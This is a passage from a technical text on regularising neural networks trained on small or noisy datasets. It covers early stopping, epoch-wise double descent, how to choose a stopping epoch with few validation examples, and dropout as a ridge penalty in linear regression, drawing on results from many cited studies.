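In an experiment from *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained networks with one hidden layer on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits, with each digit equally common. They varied the width from 2 to 10,000 units, used no explicit regularisation and trained until the network converged or made no training errors. As reported earlier, test error fell as width increased. This held even with 100 images, although the fall was faster with more. A network with ten hidden units has 7,960 weights, so it is unsurprising that it could fit 100 images. The finding that ten units also fitted all 60,000 is harder to believe, but the result for small samples doesn't depend on it.

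This is good evidence that a very large network need not do badly on a very small dataset, but MNIST is a favourable case. Each image has 784 pixels, almost eight for every training example. The images probably vary strongly in a few directions, which capture the broad shapes of the digits, and weakly in many others. Most importantly, MNIST has very few wrong labels, and a sample of 100 may have none. The experiment shows that wide networks find a good way to fit clean data, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they also have to fit noise.

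With noisy labels, results on images depend on where the noise is. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels at random. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and training on more images did not eliminate the increase. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes a training set of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars with random ones. Large networks did best on test data after they fitted all the random labels. Fitting random labels on cars need not disturb the boundary between cats and dogs, whereas a mislabeled cat lies among the images that the network has to classify correctly.

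Karakasis and Sidiropoulos also trained networks of 1,000 to 20,000 hidden units, and two-layer networks of matching size, on small tables of data. They compared the network with the lowest validation error with the best one that had fitted its training data almost exactly. The regression results, as relative squared error on test data, were:

| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Lowest validation error | After fitting the training data |
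| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drag on yachts | 6 | 150 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Protein structure | 9 | 250 | 0.263 | 0.533 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 200 | 0.101 | 0.223 |
| Robot arm | 21 | 250 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

The yacht data have the fewest inputs, but their outputs are almost perfectly predictable, so there was almost no noise to fit and overfitting did no harm. On the protein and diabetes data, even the best network left much of the variation in the outputs unexplained, and overfitting doubled the error. The nearest-neighbour rule would also give about double the best network's error if all of that error were noise. The σ²/d formula for kernels predicts an increase of only about a tenth for nine or ten inputs, which shows that a large-sample limit can be a poor guide at 200 examples.

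## What early stopping controls and what it does not

Early stopping is the usual remedy for the kind of overfitting that doubled the error on the protein and diabetes data. Gradient descent moves a network's weights along a path from their starting values to a fit of the training data. Early stopping controls where on that path training ends, but not the path itself, so it works only if the path passes through a good model.

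### How far each direction has moved

In linear regression we can write down the whole path. Take one of the perpendicular directions in which the training inputs vary, and let v be their variance along it. Let b* be the coefficient that gradient descent would eventually reach in that direction. With step size η (the learning rate), one step changes the current coefficient from b to b + ηv(b* − b). The gap to b* therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − ηv at every step, and after t steps from zero

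b = [1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ] b*.

The bracket is the fraction of the final coefficient learned so far. Coefficients along strong directions, where v is large, get close to their final values within a few steps, while those along weak directions barely change.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect. If the penalty per training example is c, ridge regression multiplies b* by v/(v + c). In weak directions this is about v/c, and the fraction learned by gradient descent is about ηtv, so the two agree when c = 1/(ηt). Doubling the training time is thus roughly equivalent to halving the penalty. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching penalty is 0.1:

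| Variance of the direction (v) | Fraction kept by early stopping | Fraction kept by ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Early stopping leaves the strong directions almost unchanged, while ridge still shrinks them a little. No single ridge penalty exactly reproduces a stopped model, because the matching penalty differs across directions. According to *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Ali and co-authors showed in 2019 that when the ridge penalty is matched to the stopping time, the stopped model's error is at most a constant multiple of the ridge model's error.

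The formula also applies to networks whose weights barely change during training, since these behave like linear regressions. Other networks often show the same order of learning. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the training images mislabelled. For the first 100 to 300 epochs, the networks learned only the correctly labelled images. They fitted the wrong labels later, so stopping before then would have kept most of the noise out.

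### Signal that training reaches late

The fraction learned along a direction depends on its variance, the step size and the training time, not on whether the direction carries signal or noise. Early stopping can therefore separate signal from noise only where gradient descent learns the signal first.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) gives an example with two independent features. The strong feature has standard deviation 1 and a true coefficient of 1.5. The weak feature has standard deviation 0.15 and a true coefficient of 10. Each contributes a variance of 2.25 to the output. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap in the strong feature's coefficient, but only 0.11 per cent in the weak feature's.

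If there are many more examples than features, the excess risk due to one feature after t steps is approximately

U(t) = s(1 − ηv)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)[1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ]²,

where s is the variance that the feature contributes to the output. The term with s is squared bias, which falls as training learns the signal. The other term is variance, which rises towards σ²/n, the cost of one coefficient in ordinary least squares. Their sum is U-shaped and reaches its minimum when the fraction learned is s/(s + σ²/n).

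Suppose there are 50 examples and the noise variance is 100, so σ²/n is 2. If only the strong feature affects the target, early stopping works well. At step 15 the excess risk is 1.06, compared with 2.25 for always predicting zero and 4 for training to the end. By then, gradient descent has barely changed the weak feature's coefficient, so it has fitted almost none of the noise there.

If only the weak feature predicts the target, no stopping time does noticeably better than predicting zero, because gradient descent fits the noise in the strong feature long before it learns the signal in the weak one. Ridge regression has the same problem, since it also shrinks weak directions most.

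### Two U-shaped curves and a double descent

In the original example both features matter, and the total excess risk is the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their minima at very different times:

| Step | Strong feature | Weak feature | Total excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
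| End of training | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total error falls, rises, falls again and finally climbs to 4. This is double descent over training time, often called epoch-wise double descent. Someone who stops training soon after the error first starts to rise gets the model from about step 16 and misses the better one at step 670.

Changing the step sizes gives a better model than either of these. Heckel and Yilmaz show that choosing step sizes so that both curves reach their minima together removes the double descent and lowers the best error. Here, raising the weak feature's step size from 0.05 to 2.22 makes the two curves coincide, and the total excess risk falls to 2.12 at step 15, almost a third below the best value in the table. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training, a common practice, has exactly the same effect.

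Rescaling does not always help. If the weak feature carried no signal, the larger step size would raise the excess risk at step 15 from 1.06 to 1.64, because training would fit the noise in both features equally fast. The ideal step sizes depend on how much signal each feature carries, which the modeller rarely knows. Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes as additional hyperparameters, but this is difficult with few examples.

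The double descent also needs enough noise. With a noise variance of 25 instead of 100, the rise in the strong feature's curve is too small to outweigh the fall in the weak feature's curve, so the total falls steadily until about step 1,500.

In neural networks, different layers can act like the two features. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random labels and found that the final layer learned much faster than the convolutional layers. Giving the final layer a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In a ResNet-18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers had a similar effect. These results are experimental. Their theory for neural networks covers only very wide ones with a single hidden layer, where an upper bound on the test error is made up of many such overlapping curves.

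### Is longer training like a larger model?

Baldi and Chauvin described double descent over training time in 1991. Nakkiran and colleagues later showed that it is common in modern networks. In their explanation, which is based on effective model complexity, a large network passes through the interpolation threshold during training, and its test error peaks there.

"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) reports test error during training for ResNet18s of different widths, with 20 per cent label noise. In small networks, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so they did best if training stopped early. In large networks it fell, rose and fell again. The paper concludes that early stopping helps only in a "relatively narrow" range of model sizes, around the size that can only just fit the training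 set.

Heckel and Yilmaz reject the explanation. A model with two coefficients can never fit 50 noisy examples exactly, however long it trains, so the example above has a double descent without coming near an interpolation threshold. They also measured bias and variance in the five-layer network. Variance rose throughout training, whereas it usually rises and then falls as networks become wider.

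Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They solved a linear model in which the noise affects only the strong directions, while the weak directions carry clean signal. Depending on the noise level and the ratio of features to examples, early stopping in this model can be best, unnecessary or harmful. They then trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 per cent random labels, using ten seeds per setting, and found the same patterns:

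| Random labels | Standard-width ResNet18 (64 channels in the first stage) |
| --- | --- |
| None | Test error falls throughout training |
| 2.5 to 5 per cent | Double descent, with the lowest error at the end of training |
| 10 per cent | Double descent, with the lowest error at the first minimum |

Stopping when validation error rises would give a worse model than full training in the middle row and a better one in the bottom row.

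Stephenson and Lee also removed the double descent in two ways. First, they kept only the 100 strongest components of the training images, which contain 90 per cent of their variance. This raised the test error, which suggests that the weak components were slow to learn but useful. Second, they trained the network as usual and then replaced its last-layer weights with values from a formula that approximates the result of endless training. This removed the peak, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than after ordinary training. Because the replacement makes the network fit more of the training set without producing a peak, they regard it as a counterexample to Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis.

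*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) solves another model and also traces double descent to features or layers that train at different speeds. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that a second layer adds a further cause, which single-layer regression models cannot show.

Different learning speeds therefore seem the better explanation of the curve, because changing the speeds removes it. Effective model complexity is still a useful guide to which networks show the curve. In the experiment by Kubo and colleagues, only the largest of three networks had a second descent, which began at about epoch 7,000. Test loss levelled off in the middle network and rose in the smallest, although both trained for a million epochs. Even the smallest had more than 3.6 million weights for 50,000 images, and all three fitted the wrong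 labels about equally well by the end, so fitting the noise was not enough to cause a second descent.

Stephenson and Lee found that when 10 per cent of labels were random, early stopping helped both the standard ResNet18 and a wider network. The claim that it helps only in a narrow range of network sizes is therefore too strong for noisy data.

### Evidence from small training sets

The best evidence for early stopping comes from small training sets. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, trained networks with a single hidden layer on seven problems, including pronouncing English words, steering a car from camera images and modelling a robot arm. Each training set had between 100 and 1,000 examples, and the networks had from 2 to 800 hidden units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights.

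With early stopping, the largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to establish. A network that was slightly too small usually did worse than one that was far too large. Small networks also overfitted when trained for too long, most clearly on the pronunciation task, so they needed early stopping too.

To find out why large networks did so well, they trained a network with 800 hidden units on the pronunciation task and compared its predictions after each epoch with those of the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units. As training proceeded, the large network's predictions were closest to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, and so on in order of size. The squared differences between networks were about 200 to 400, while each network's error was about 1,600. Stopping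 a large network early therefore produced much the same model as training a smaller one of the right size.

In the comparison by Caruana and colleagues, the result depended on the training method. Conjugate gradient, a faster optimiser than gradient descent, reached lower training error on a small curve-fitting problem but overfitted more, especially in large networks. Early stopping can choose only among the models produced during training, and conjugate gradient produces different ones. The comparison also used a large test set to find the best epoch for each smaller network. Someone with only a hundred examples has to choose the epoch using far less data.

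Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, found a similar benefit in networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into 15 classes. When every network trained well past the interpolation threshold, test error showed the usual peak as width increased, and the largest networks did no better than the best small ones. With 3,000 training events, keeping each network's best epoch removed the peak, and error fell steadily with width. With 150,000 events and a much deeper network, a peak remained even at the best epoch, but a network with a billion weights clearly beat the small ones.

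The best epoch in this study was the one with the lowest error on the test set, so the same data were used to select the model and measure its error. This makes every early-stopped result look somewhat better than it would on new events. The benefit may be smaller when the epoch has to be chosen on separate validation data. Depth and sample size changed together, so we can't tell which brought the peak back.

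Vigl and Heinrich also looked for double descent over training time. A network trained on 40,000 examples to estimate the momentum of particle jets showed it, but the error fell lower in the first descent than in the second, so stopping early was better. On collision data, large networks showed double descent when some classes were much rarer than others, but not when the classes were equally common. They suspect that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features. The unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large, which could have contributed.

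The best stopping time changes with the size of the network. Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, derived it for linear regression with d independent features, in a setting where the output depends on only a few combinations of them. When d is much larger than n, the best time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, is approximately

(n/d) ln(1 + r²/σ²),

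where r² is the signal strength and σ² the noise variance. With 100 examples, a signal four times as strong as the noise and a step size of 0.001, the best time is about 160 steps for 1,000 features but only 16 for 10,000. More examples allow longer training. Shen and colleagues found the same effect of size in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent label noise, where wider networks reached their best test error earlier.

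A larger model should train for longer if it is given only some of the features that matter, and for less time if it is given all of them. A modeller who changes a network's width therefore cannot keep the old number of epochs, and doesn't know in advance whether to raise or lower it.

### When training to the end is better

Stopping early can also raise the error when many training labels are random. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, from October 2026, gives an exact condition for when early stopping helps a kernel method trained by gradient descent. The analysis assumes that each label is +1 or −1, with a share ε of the labels random and the rest following the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. It also assumes that the numbers of examples and inputs grow large in proportion.

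As in the random-feature networks of the second section, the kernel splits into a linear part of size μ₁, which learns the rule, and a nonlinear remainder of size μ⋆, which can fit the random labels and acts as a built-in ridge penalty. Early stopping beats training to the end exactly when

μ₁²/μ⋆² > a²/(1 − a²), with a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π.

Here a² is the share of the variance in the labels that a linear predictor can explain, so the right-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. Mei and Montanari's condition for when a very wide random-feature network needs an extra ridge penalty is the same. Early stopping, like that extra penalty, helps only if the built-in one is too weak. The threshold falls as the labels become noisier:

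| Share of random labels | Early stopping helps if μ₁²/μ⋆² is above |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 1.06 |
| 20 per cent | 0.69 |
| 30 per cent | 0.45 |
| 50 per cent | 0.19 |

The very wide ReLU networks that Mei and Montanari studied have a ratio of about 2.75, so by this rule early stopping always helps them. Kernels with a larger nonlinear part can perform best when they fit every random label. The number of training examples affects how much early stopping helps, but not the threshold.

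The gain from early stopping is often small. For a kernel with μ₁²/μ⋆² of about 0.53, early stopping helps only when more than 26 per cent of the labels are random, and it then lowers the calculated test error by a few tenths of a percentage point. Whenever early stopping helps, the best ridge penalty does slightly better, because it can shrink each direction by exactly the right amount, which early stopping cannot do.

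The same researchers also trained neural networks on the cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars from the previous section. In shallow networks and those with fixed features, test error eventually rose as the networks fitted the random labels, so early stopping helped. Large, deep convolutional networks did best after fitting every random label, and early stopping did not visibly help them. The same was true when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars.

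These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stephenson and Lee, whose standard ResNet18 did better at its first minimum even though only 10 per cent of the labels were random. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the number of images and the training settings, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. The kernel theory shows that fitting the noise can be the best choice, but it doesn't explain how a deep network learns features that make this true. Shallow networks, which got worse with long training in this experiment, are usually the better choice for small tables of data.

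## Choosing when to stop with few validation examples

Even when training produces a good model at some epoch, the modeller has to identify that epoch, usually by tracking the error on a few held-out examples. A small validation set can lead the modeller to choose the wrong epoch, and its examples can't be used for training.

### How much luck is in the lowest point

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the validation set has 50 examples. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 74 and 86 per cent would both be unsurprising. Early stopping compares hundreds of such scores and keeps the best. If ten unrelated classifiers all had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and each was tested on its own 50 examples, the best score would be about 88 per cent on average.

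Successive epochs of one training run make similar predictions and are scored on the same 50 validation examples, so some of the chance error cancels when we compare them, but much of it remains. If two epochs have the same true accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10 per cent of inputs, the difference between their validation scores has a standard error of √(0.1/50), or 4.5 points, which is more than two examples. An epoch that is truly 2 points better will therefore often look worse.

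A larger validation set reduces the role of luck in choosing when to stop but leaves fewer examples for training. The table shows this tradeoff for a dataset of 100 examples. The last column uses the formula from the second section for a regression with 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1.

| Examples held out | Standard error of an 80 per cent accuracy | Excess risk after fitting the rest |
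| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.25 |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 0.29 |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 0.34 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.69 |

Holding out half the data nearly triples the regression's excess risk, and the accuracy estimate is still poor. People often recover the held-out data by retraining on all 100 examples for the number of epochs chosen by validation. But in the linear model of Shen and colleagues, the best training time is proportional to the number of examples, so a time chosen by training on 50 examples would be about half the best time for 100.

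The standard demonstration of early stopping avoids this problem by using plenty of validation data. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trains a convolutional network on 12 noisy images to tell plus signs from circles. The network fits all 12 perfectly. Its validation loss falls to 0.456 at epoch 277 of 400, then climbs to 0.573. Giving every image a probability of one half would produce a loss of 0.693. At the end of training, the trained network classifies 72.7 per cent of the validation images correctly.

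The validation set has 150 images, more than ten times as many as the training set. Someone who had 162 labelled images would train on most of them. With only 12 images, a person might hold out three, and accuracy on three images can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. Validation accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points when Birchfield trained a slightly larger network on 12 images with eight different seeds.

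### Patience and the first minimum

During training, nobody can tell whether the validation curve has reached its lowest point, so most software uses a patience rule, which ends training once the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs. The modeller then keeps the weights from the best epoch.

A patience rule can miss a later, lower minimum. In the two-feature regression of the previous section, test error reaches its first minimum at step 16 and does not drop below that value until about step 350. Even if test error were measured without noise, any patience much shorter than 335 steps would select the model from step 16.

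When the validation curve is noisy, a short patience can also end training before the first minimum, after several unlucky scores in a row. A long patience avoids this, but it evaluates more epochs, so the best validation score is more likely to be due to luck.

The choice of validation score matters too, because loss and accuracy can be at their best in different epochs. The cross-entropy loss for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Suppose a two-class problem has 50 validation examples, and between two epochs p falls from 0.1 to 0.001 for one example, rises from 0.45 to 0.55 for two others, and stays the same for the rest. The first example stays misclassified, but its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9. The other two become correct, so accuracy rises by 4 points, yet the average loss also rises, by about 0.08. With so few examples, one confident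 mistake can determine when training stops if the stopping rule uses loss.

### Stopping early or choosing afterwards

A patience rule uses the validation score both to end the run and to pick the epoch. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses in *Don't stop me now*. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 20,000 epochs on 26 tabular datasets of 1,000 to 45,211 rows. The number of weights ranged from 0.3 to 50 times the number of training examples. They compared the epoch that had the best validation score in the whole run to the one that a patience of 20 would have kept.

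For each run, they measured how far the test score at the chosen epoch fell below the best test score at any epoch, as a percentage of that best score. The table gives the shortfall that 95 per cent of runs trained with cross-entropy loss did not exceed. Macro-F1 is a classification score that gives every class equal weight, however rare.

| Test score | Validation score used | Whole run | Patience of 20 |
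| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Loss | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4 | 19.8 |
| Macro-F1 | Loss | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1 | 43.4 |

Validation accuracy was the better guide for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run, but the worse one for deciding when to stop training. One likely reason is that accuracy on 50 examples changes in steps of 2 points, and this rule does not count a tie as an improvement. Accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still learning.

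A patience of 20 is very short for a run of 20,000 epochs, and a longer one might have narrowed the difference. The best test score across all epochs is also partly luck, so even an ideal stopping rule would fall somewhat short of it. Apicella and colleagues left out tables with fewer than 1,000 rows because small validation sets are unreliable, so even their smallest validation sets had about 135 examples. They did not vary the size of the validation set separately.

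Training to the end on a few hundred examples takes little computation, so it is safer to save the weights at intervals during a long run and choose among them afterwards. This removes the risk of stopping too soon, but the choice still depends partly on luck.

The difference between choosing by validation loss and by validation accuracy was much larger on images. With a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, choosing the stopping point from the whole run by validation loss gave a shortfall in accuracy of up to 18.3 per cent in 95 per cent of runs. Choosing by validation accuracy cut that to 1.8 per cent. C-Loss, which caps how much any one example can add to the loss, did about as well as accuracy on images but worse than both on tabular data, where its shortfall by the same measure was 19.3 per cent.

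### When early stopping made survival predictions worse

In medical data, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, found that early stopping mostly lowered performance. They used records of 1,936 breast cancer patients with nine predictors each. Two neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, estimated each patient's risk of dying of breast cancer over time, allowing for deaths from other causes. Sierra's team trained each network either for a fixed 300 epochs or with a patience of 20, and averaged the results over five test folds:

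| Measure | Network | 300 epochs | Early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error over the whole follow-up (lower is better) | DeSurv | 0.152 | 0.184 |
| | DeepHit | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Separating patients by five-year risk (higher is better) | DeSurv | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| | DeepHit | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| Ranking patients over the whole follow-up (higher is better) | DeSurv | 0.679 | 0.651 |
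| | DeepHit | 0.626 | 0.669 |

Only DeepHit's ranking over the whole follow-up improved. Sierra and colleagues attribute the worse results to a conflict between two criteria. They chose each network's settings, such as its width and learning rate, by prediction error, but based early stopping on the network's own training loss. The selection therefore partly favored settings that suited that loss. DeepHit's loss includes a term that rewards correct ranking, which is consistent with its improvement.

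The evidence is limited because it comes from a single dataset and the confidence intervals overlap. DeSurv's median prediction error rose only from 0.152 to 0.156, so most of the increase in its average error came from one or two bad folds. The validation sets held roughly 500 patients, so noise from a tiny validation set is not the obvious cause.

The alternative to early stopping, training for 300 epochs, was also sensible, because that number came from earlier work on DeSurv and the available settings included dropout and weight decay. A modeller without such a guide to training time might benefit more from early stopping.

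### Does tuning on the test set matter?

When the held-out set is large, the part of a selected score that comes from luck can be small. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by deliberately choosing settings on the test set, which is normally against the rules, and comparing the results with those from choosing on validation data. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five classification tasks. For each architecture, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the seed and, on four of the tasks, the length of training, and picked the best combination by each method. They repeated everything on 30 random splits of the data.

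Picking on the test set always flattered the result, and the inflation tended to be larger when the test set was smaller. These are averages over the eight architectures:

| Task | Test examples | Inflation in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11,040 | 0.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 1,763 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 750 | 1.3 |
| One-dimensional digits (MNIST-1D) | 736 | 1.1 |
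| Textual entailment (RTE) | 509 | 1.8 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and task, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every architecture had the same advantage, the ranking barely changed, and the best architecture was the same on all five tasks. Tuning on the test set inflated the reported score but did not produce worse models. On 2,000 new photographs similar to CIFAR-10, models tuned on the test set scored 86.12 per cent and models tuned on validation data scored 86.16 per cent.

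This result does not cover small samples, because the smallest test set had about 509 examples, ten times the 50 in the earlier calculation. If the inflation grows in proportion to the standard error, the 1.8 points on textual entailment would become nearly 6 points with 50 examples. This extrapolation is rough, but an inflation of that size would hide most real differences between models. Fregonara and colleagues did not test regression, and their language models were pretrained on large amounts of text.

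The stable rankings also depend on averaging over 30 splits, and someone with one small dataset has only one split. When the researchers compared rankings from two splits, with all tuning done on validation data, an average of 2.5 to 7.2 of the 28 pairs of architectures changed order, depending on the task. They do not recommend tuning on the test set, and with 50 test examples there is no good reason to do it.

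### Stopping without validation data

Stopping rules that need no validation set leave every example for training, but they rely on assumptions about the task or the model instead.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a stopping rule for classifiers. After each epoch, the rule counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and keeps the weights from when the average first stops falling. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on mislabelled images, predictions changed less often while the network learned the correct labels, then more often when it began to fit the wrong ones. Test error started to rise at about the same time.

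The rule assumes that some labels are wrong and that the network learns the correct ones first. The evidence linking unstable predictions to test error is experimental. The rule uses predicted classes, so it does not apply directly to regression. It stops at the first minimum, so it would miss a second descent. With 100 training examples, often only a few predictions would change per epoch, so the count would be noisy.

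Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, calculate a stopping time before any training. Their rule applies to linear regression, starting from coefficients of zero. Apart from a term that does not change during training, the expected absolute error on new data is, with high probability, at most

average absolute training error + 2C‖b‖/√n,

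where ‖b‖ is the length of the coefficient vector, C is a bound on the typical length of an input vector, and n is the number of examples. The first term falls as training fits the data, and the second grows with the coefficients. In a linear model both follow from a formula, so one can solve for the time at which the sum stops falling. The same formula gives the sum after endless training. If that is lower, stopping at the first minimum may be a mistake.

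The rule minimises an upper bound on the test error, and the bound can be loose. With five standardised inputs, 100 examples and a coefficient vector of length 1, the second term is 0.45, nearly half the standard deviation of the signal. Hoang and colleagues say their method suits models with no more parameters than examples. They extend it to neural networks by fixing the network's features and training only a linear model on them, so the rule cannot be used to decide when to stop training the features.

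## Dropout on small datasets

Dropout can run without a stopping rule, which would leave every example for training, but it has its own setting, the keep-probability q. This is the chance that a unit stays on in a given training step. Srivastava and colleagues recommend about 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs, but all but one of their datasets had tens of thousands of examples or more. The best values may be quite different with a hundred examples, and linear regression shows why.

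### The algorithm

Training with dropout repeats four steps:

1. For each example in the batch, draw a 1 (with probability q) or a 0 for every unit subject to dropout, and multiply the unit's output by it. The units that remain form a "thinned" network.
2. Compute the thinned network's prediction and its error.
3. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight. A weight attached to a dropped unit gets a gradient of zero from this example.
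4. Average the gradients over the batch, adjust the weights, and start again with new random draws.

When the trained network makes predictions, every unit is switched on and its outgoing weights are multiplied by q. For example, if a unit's output is 3, its outgoing weight is 2 and q = 0.5, it passes on 6 in half of the training steps and 0 in the others, which averages 3. Without the rescaling, the next layer would receive 6 for every prediction. Most software instead divides the output of each surviving unit by q during training, so the finished network needs no change. Birchfield calls this "inverted dropout".

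Dropout typically makes training two to three times longer, because every example trains a different thinned network and the gradients are noisy.

### Two explanations of why it helps

One explanation for dropout's effect is that it approximates an average over many smaller networks. A network with 128 droppable units has 2¹²⁸ thinned versions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST by averaging the predictions of thinned networks sampled at random for each test digit. Averaging about 50 of them matched the single full network with rescaled weights, and averaging more did only slightly better, so the rescaled network approximates the average well. But all the thinned networks train on the same examples, so averaging cannot remove a mistake they share.

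The other explanation is that dropout prevents units from relying on one another. In ordinary training, a unit may learn to correct the errors of particular other units. Srivastava and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and argue that these corrections work on the training data but fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any unit during training, each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. They compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

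Their evidence comes from networks that compress and reconstruct MNIST digits. Individual hidden units detected edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the one trained without it. But the two networks reconstructed new digits about equally well, so this experiment does not show that the cleaner features lowered test error.

### Dropout in linear regression

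With dropout on the inputs xⱼ of a linear regression with weights wⱼ, the prediction for one training example is the sum of zⱼxⱼwⱼ, where each zⱼ is independently 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The average prediction over the random draws is q times the sum of xⱼwⱼ. Each zⱼ has variance q(1 − q), so the variance of the prediction is q(1 − q) times the sum of xⱼ²wⱼ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance.

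Now write bⱼ = qwⱼ for the rescaled weights that the model uses on new data. Summing over all the training examples, dropout minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + [(1 − q)/q] (L₁b₁² + L₂b₂² + …),

where Lⱼ is the squared length of feature j, the sum of its squared values in the training set. This is least squares with a ridge penalty that is heavier for features with larger values. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that it amounts to ordinary ridge regression on features rescaled to equal length.

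If the features are orthogonal (perpendicular as columns of X), each coefficient has its own separate problem. Let b̂ⱼ be the least-squares estimate. Dropout then chooses bⱼ to minimise

Lⱼ(bⱼ − b̂ⱼ)² + [(1 − q)/q] Lⱼbⱼ².

The squared length Lⱼ appears in both terms and cancels, so the solution is bⱼ = qb̂ⱼ. Dropout multiplies every coefficient by q, regardless of the noise or the sample size.

Take a coefficient whose true value is 0.5, and let s be the variance of its least-squares estimate. After dropout, the expected squared error is (1 − q)² × 0.25 + q²s. The table compares a small sample, where s is 1, with a large one, where s is 0.01:

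| Keep-probability | Error with few data (s = 1) | Error with many data (s = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no dropout) | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.0096 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.0650 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1604 |
| 0 (always predict zero) | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

The best q is 0.25/(0.25 + s), which is 0.2 for the small sample and 0.96 for the large one. The usual q of 0.5 cuts the error by more than two thirds in the small sample but is still worse than predicting zero. In the large sample, it makes the error more than six times as large.

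A ridge penalty of fixed size does not have this problem, because it shrinks the coefficient less as the data accumulate. The dropout penalty contains Lⱼ, so it grows as fast as the data do. Doubling the sample while keeping the same q in effect doubles the ridge penalty.

Dropout also uses the same q for every feature, useful or not. In the two-feature regression from the section on early stopping, early stopping and ridge barely helped when only the weak feature predicted the output. Dropout at its best rate (q = 0.36) reduces the excess risk from 2.25, the value for always predicting zero, to 1.44, because it shrinks strong and weak features equally. When only the strong feature predicts the output, dropout again gives 1.44, while early stopping reached 1.06.

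This derivation averages the loss over all possible random draws. Training uses one draw at a time, so with a fixed step size the weights keep moving around the solution. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that most earlier theory had averaged out this noise.

### Classification and rare features

In a linear model with orthogonal features, dropout on the inputs shrinks all coefficients by the same factor. This changes the size of each prediction but not its sign, so if the model assigns classes by sign, its decisions stay the same. Dropout can therefore lower the squared error without lowering the error rate.

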